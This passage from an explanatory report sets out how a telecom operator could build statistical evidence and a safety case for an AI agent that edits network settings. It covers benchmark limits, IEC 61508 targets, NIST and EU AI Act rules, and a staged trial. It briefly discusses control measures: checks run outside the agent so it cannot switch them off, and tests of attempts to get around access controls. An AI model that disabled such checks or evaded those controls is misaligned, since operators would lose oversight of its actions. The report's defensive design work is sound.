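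*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A second copy of the operator's model would therefore be a weak check on the first. A fixed rule is a better check where the limit is easy to state. For example, a program could reject any power setting outside the range the operator allows. The program would have to run outside the agent so that the agent can't switch it off. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests instructing an agent as carefully as a junior operator, but restricting its authority as tightly as an untrusted account's.

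Human review can also support part of the reliability claim, but the operator would have to measure how well it works. The operator could slip known harmful changes into the engineers' queue while blocking them from reaching the network. If there were 60 such changes and the engineers caught them all, the upper bound on their miss rate would be 3/60, or 5%. The operator would need to repeat this check, because the engineers might pay less attention after months in which nearly every proposal was sound.

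Staged release limits how much harm the model can do while evidence accumulates. Bishop goes further and argues that early failures can help, because engineers can fix the faults they reveal. If a product has N dangerous faults, and each failure gives engineers a chance f of successfully removing the fault behind it, the expected number of failures over the product's lifetime is at most N/f. Multiplying by a, the chance that a failure causes an accident, gives

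expected accidents ≤ N × a / f

Bishop's aircraft example assumes one fault, a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. This gives at most 0.01 expected accidents over the life of the fleet. The limit does not depend on the failure rate because Bishop assumes that the fleet stays grounded during repairs. Bishop admits that early users could face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this type of argument.

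This argument fits language models badly because they don't have a countable list of faults that engineers can remove one at a time. Retraining a model to stop one mistake may cause another. It works better for the software around the model. For example, if the agent assigns two neighbouring cells the same identity number, engineers can add a rule that permanently blocks this mistake, whatever the model proposes.

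### What standards, regulators and developers accept

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software systems that protect people from industrial hazards, sets four safety integrity levels. For protection that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, each level gives a range for the average chance that the protection fails when needed. The figures in the last column below come from applying the zero-failure bound to the upper end of each range and are not requirements of the standard.

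| Level | Allowed chance of dangerous failure per demand | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

For systems that work continuously, the targets are rates per hour, and Level 4 goes down to one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

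A perfect score on 114 tasks would fall short of Level 2, even if the tasks were independent and came from real operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating Level 4 software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. A benchmark could contribute to such testing if its items matched the operational profile. The standard also prescribes development practices for each level, but Bishop found very little evidence that following them achieves the target rates. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about what compliance proves.

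In the US, NIST's guidance on benchmarks is voluntary and sets no failure rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NAAIMES still linked to the draft in its guidance that July. NIST expects benchmark evaluations to inform purchasing decisions but acknowledges that they can't meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the twelve reliability metrics, recommends that NIST make reliability a separate objective and that evaluators state whether a result is meant to support assistance or automation.

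NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The operator needs to know at least the generalized accuracy, though neither measure covers how a model performs on the operator's own equipment.

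Two newer NIST projects address other weaknesses of public scores. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, published in August, that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST also tests models on data their developers have never seen. This should reduce the problem of test-data leaks, but the programme starts with models that interpret images, so it won't help a telecom operator yet.

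Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article also calls for resilience to errors and faults, which backup or fail-safe plans may provide, and for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It sets no numerical threshold. A benchmark score could therefore be one of the declared accuracy figures, but it couldn't establish robustness or consistent performance alone. Al-Refai and colleagues note that the Act also emphasises transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems.

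The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure. An agent that protects emergency calls might count as a safety component, while one that only improves signal quality might not. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. Operators in the EU may need to check which date now applies to their systems.

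AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in the older industries. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* said OpenAI had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

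A benchmark score can support one step of a safety case, such as a claim about how a model behaves in a particular test. OpenAI's safeguards cover the training and release of its models, including containment and monitoring. They don't show how often a telecom product built on one of those models will make a wrong change, so the operator needs its own argument.

### A safety argument for the network operator

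The operator can make its claim easier to support by narrowing it. Suppose it proposes a three-month trial in which one version of the model may edit neighbour lists and change transmit power by up to 3 decibels on 200 lightly used cells. The claim is that no more than one change in 10,000 will disrupt customers' service. At 100 changes a day, that would be at most one disruption every 100 days on average.

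| Part of the argument | Evidence needed | Role of a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't change anything outside the trial | Access controls in the network, and failed attempts to get around them | None |
| No more than 1 in 100 proposed changes is harmful | 300 recent faults from the operator's records, in the proportions that occur at work, with no harmful proposal when engineers check | Helps choose which models to test |
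| A separate check stops at least 99 of every 100 harmful changes | 300 known harmful changes, all stopped | None |
| A harmful change that gets through does little damage | A limit of one cell at a time, and rehearsals of automatic reversal | None |
| The claim stays true during the trial | Logs of every change, a rule for stopping, and new tests after any update | A rerun can give early warning that an update has changed the model |

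The second and third parts together give 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Each 1/100 is a 95% bound, so the operator can be at least 90% confident that both hold. This takes 600 trials, while testing the whole system directly would take 30,000.

The saving depends on how closely the 300 known harmful changes resemble the ones this model would make. The operator could collect them from weaker models, earlier versions and engineers' past mistakes, but some of these may be easier to catch than the model's own errors. If the checking program misses the model's errors more often than it misses the collected ones, the true rate of disruption will be higher than 1 in 10,000. Some direct testing of the whole system would help reveal this.

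The operator can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop the trial. If the claim is true, the chance of two or more disruptions in the first 1,000 changes is less than 0.5%. The operator could pause the trial to investigate after one disruption, and withdraw the claim after two.

The vendor's score of 90 out of 100 doesn't support the operator's claim. If one proposed change in ten were harmful, the model would almost certainly propose at least one harmful change over 300 faults. Even with a check that stopped 99% of harmful changes, one proposed change in 1,000 would disrupt service, or one every ten days. Some of the ten failures may have been harmless, such as a repair that did nothing, but the score doesn't show how many. Unless the model does much better on these two kinds of change than it did on the benchmark, an engineer should approve each one.

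Those approvals would also produce the missing evidence. At 100 changes a day, the operator would have 300 reviewed proposals after three days, but it should spread the sample over several weeks so that one storm or software update doesn't account for most of the faults.
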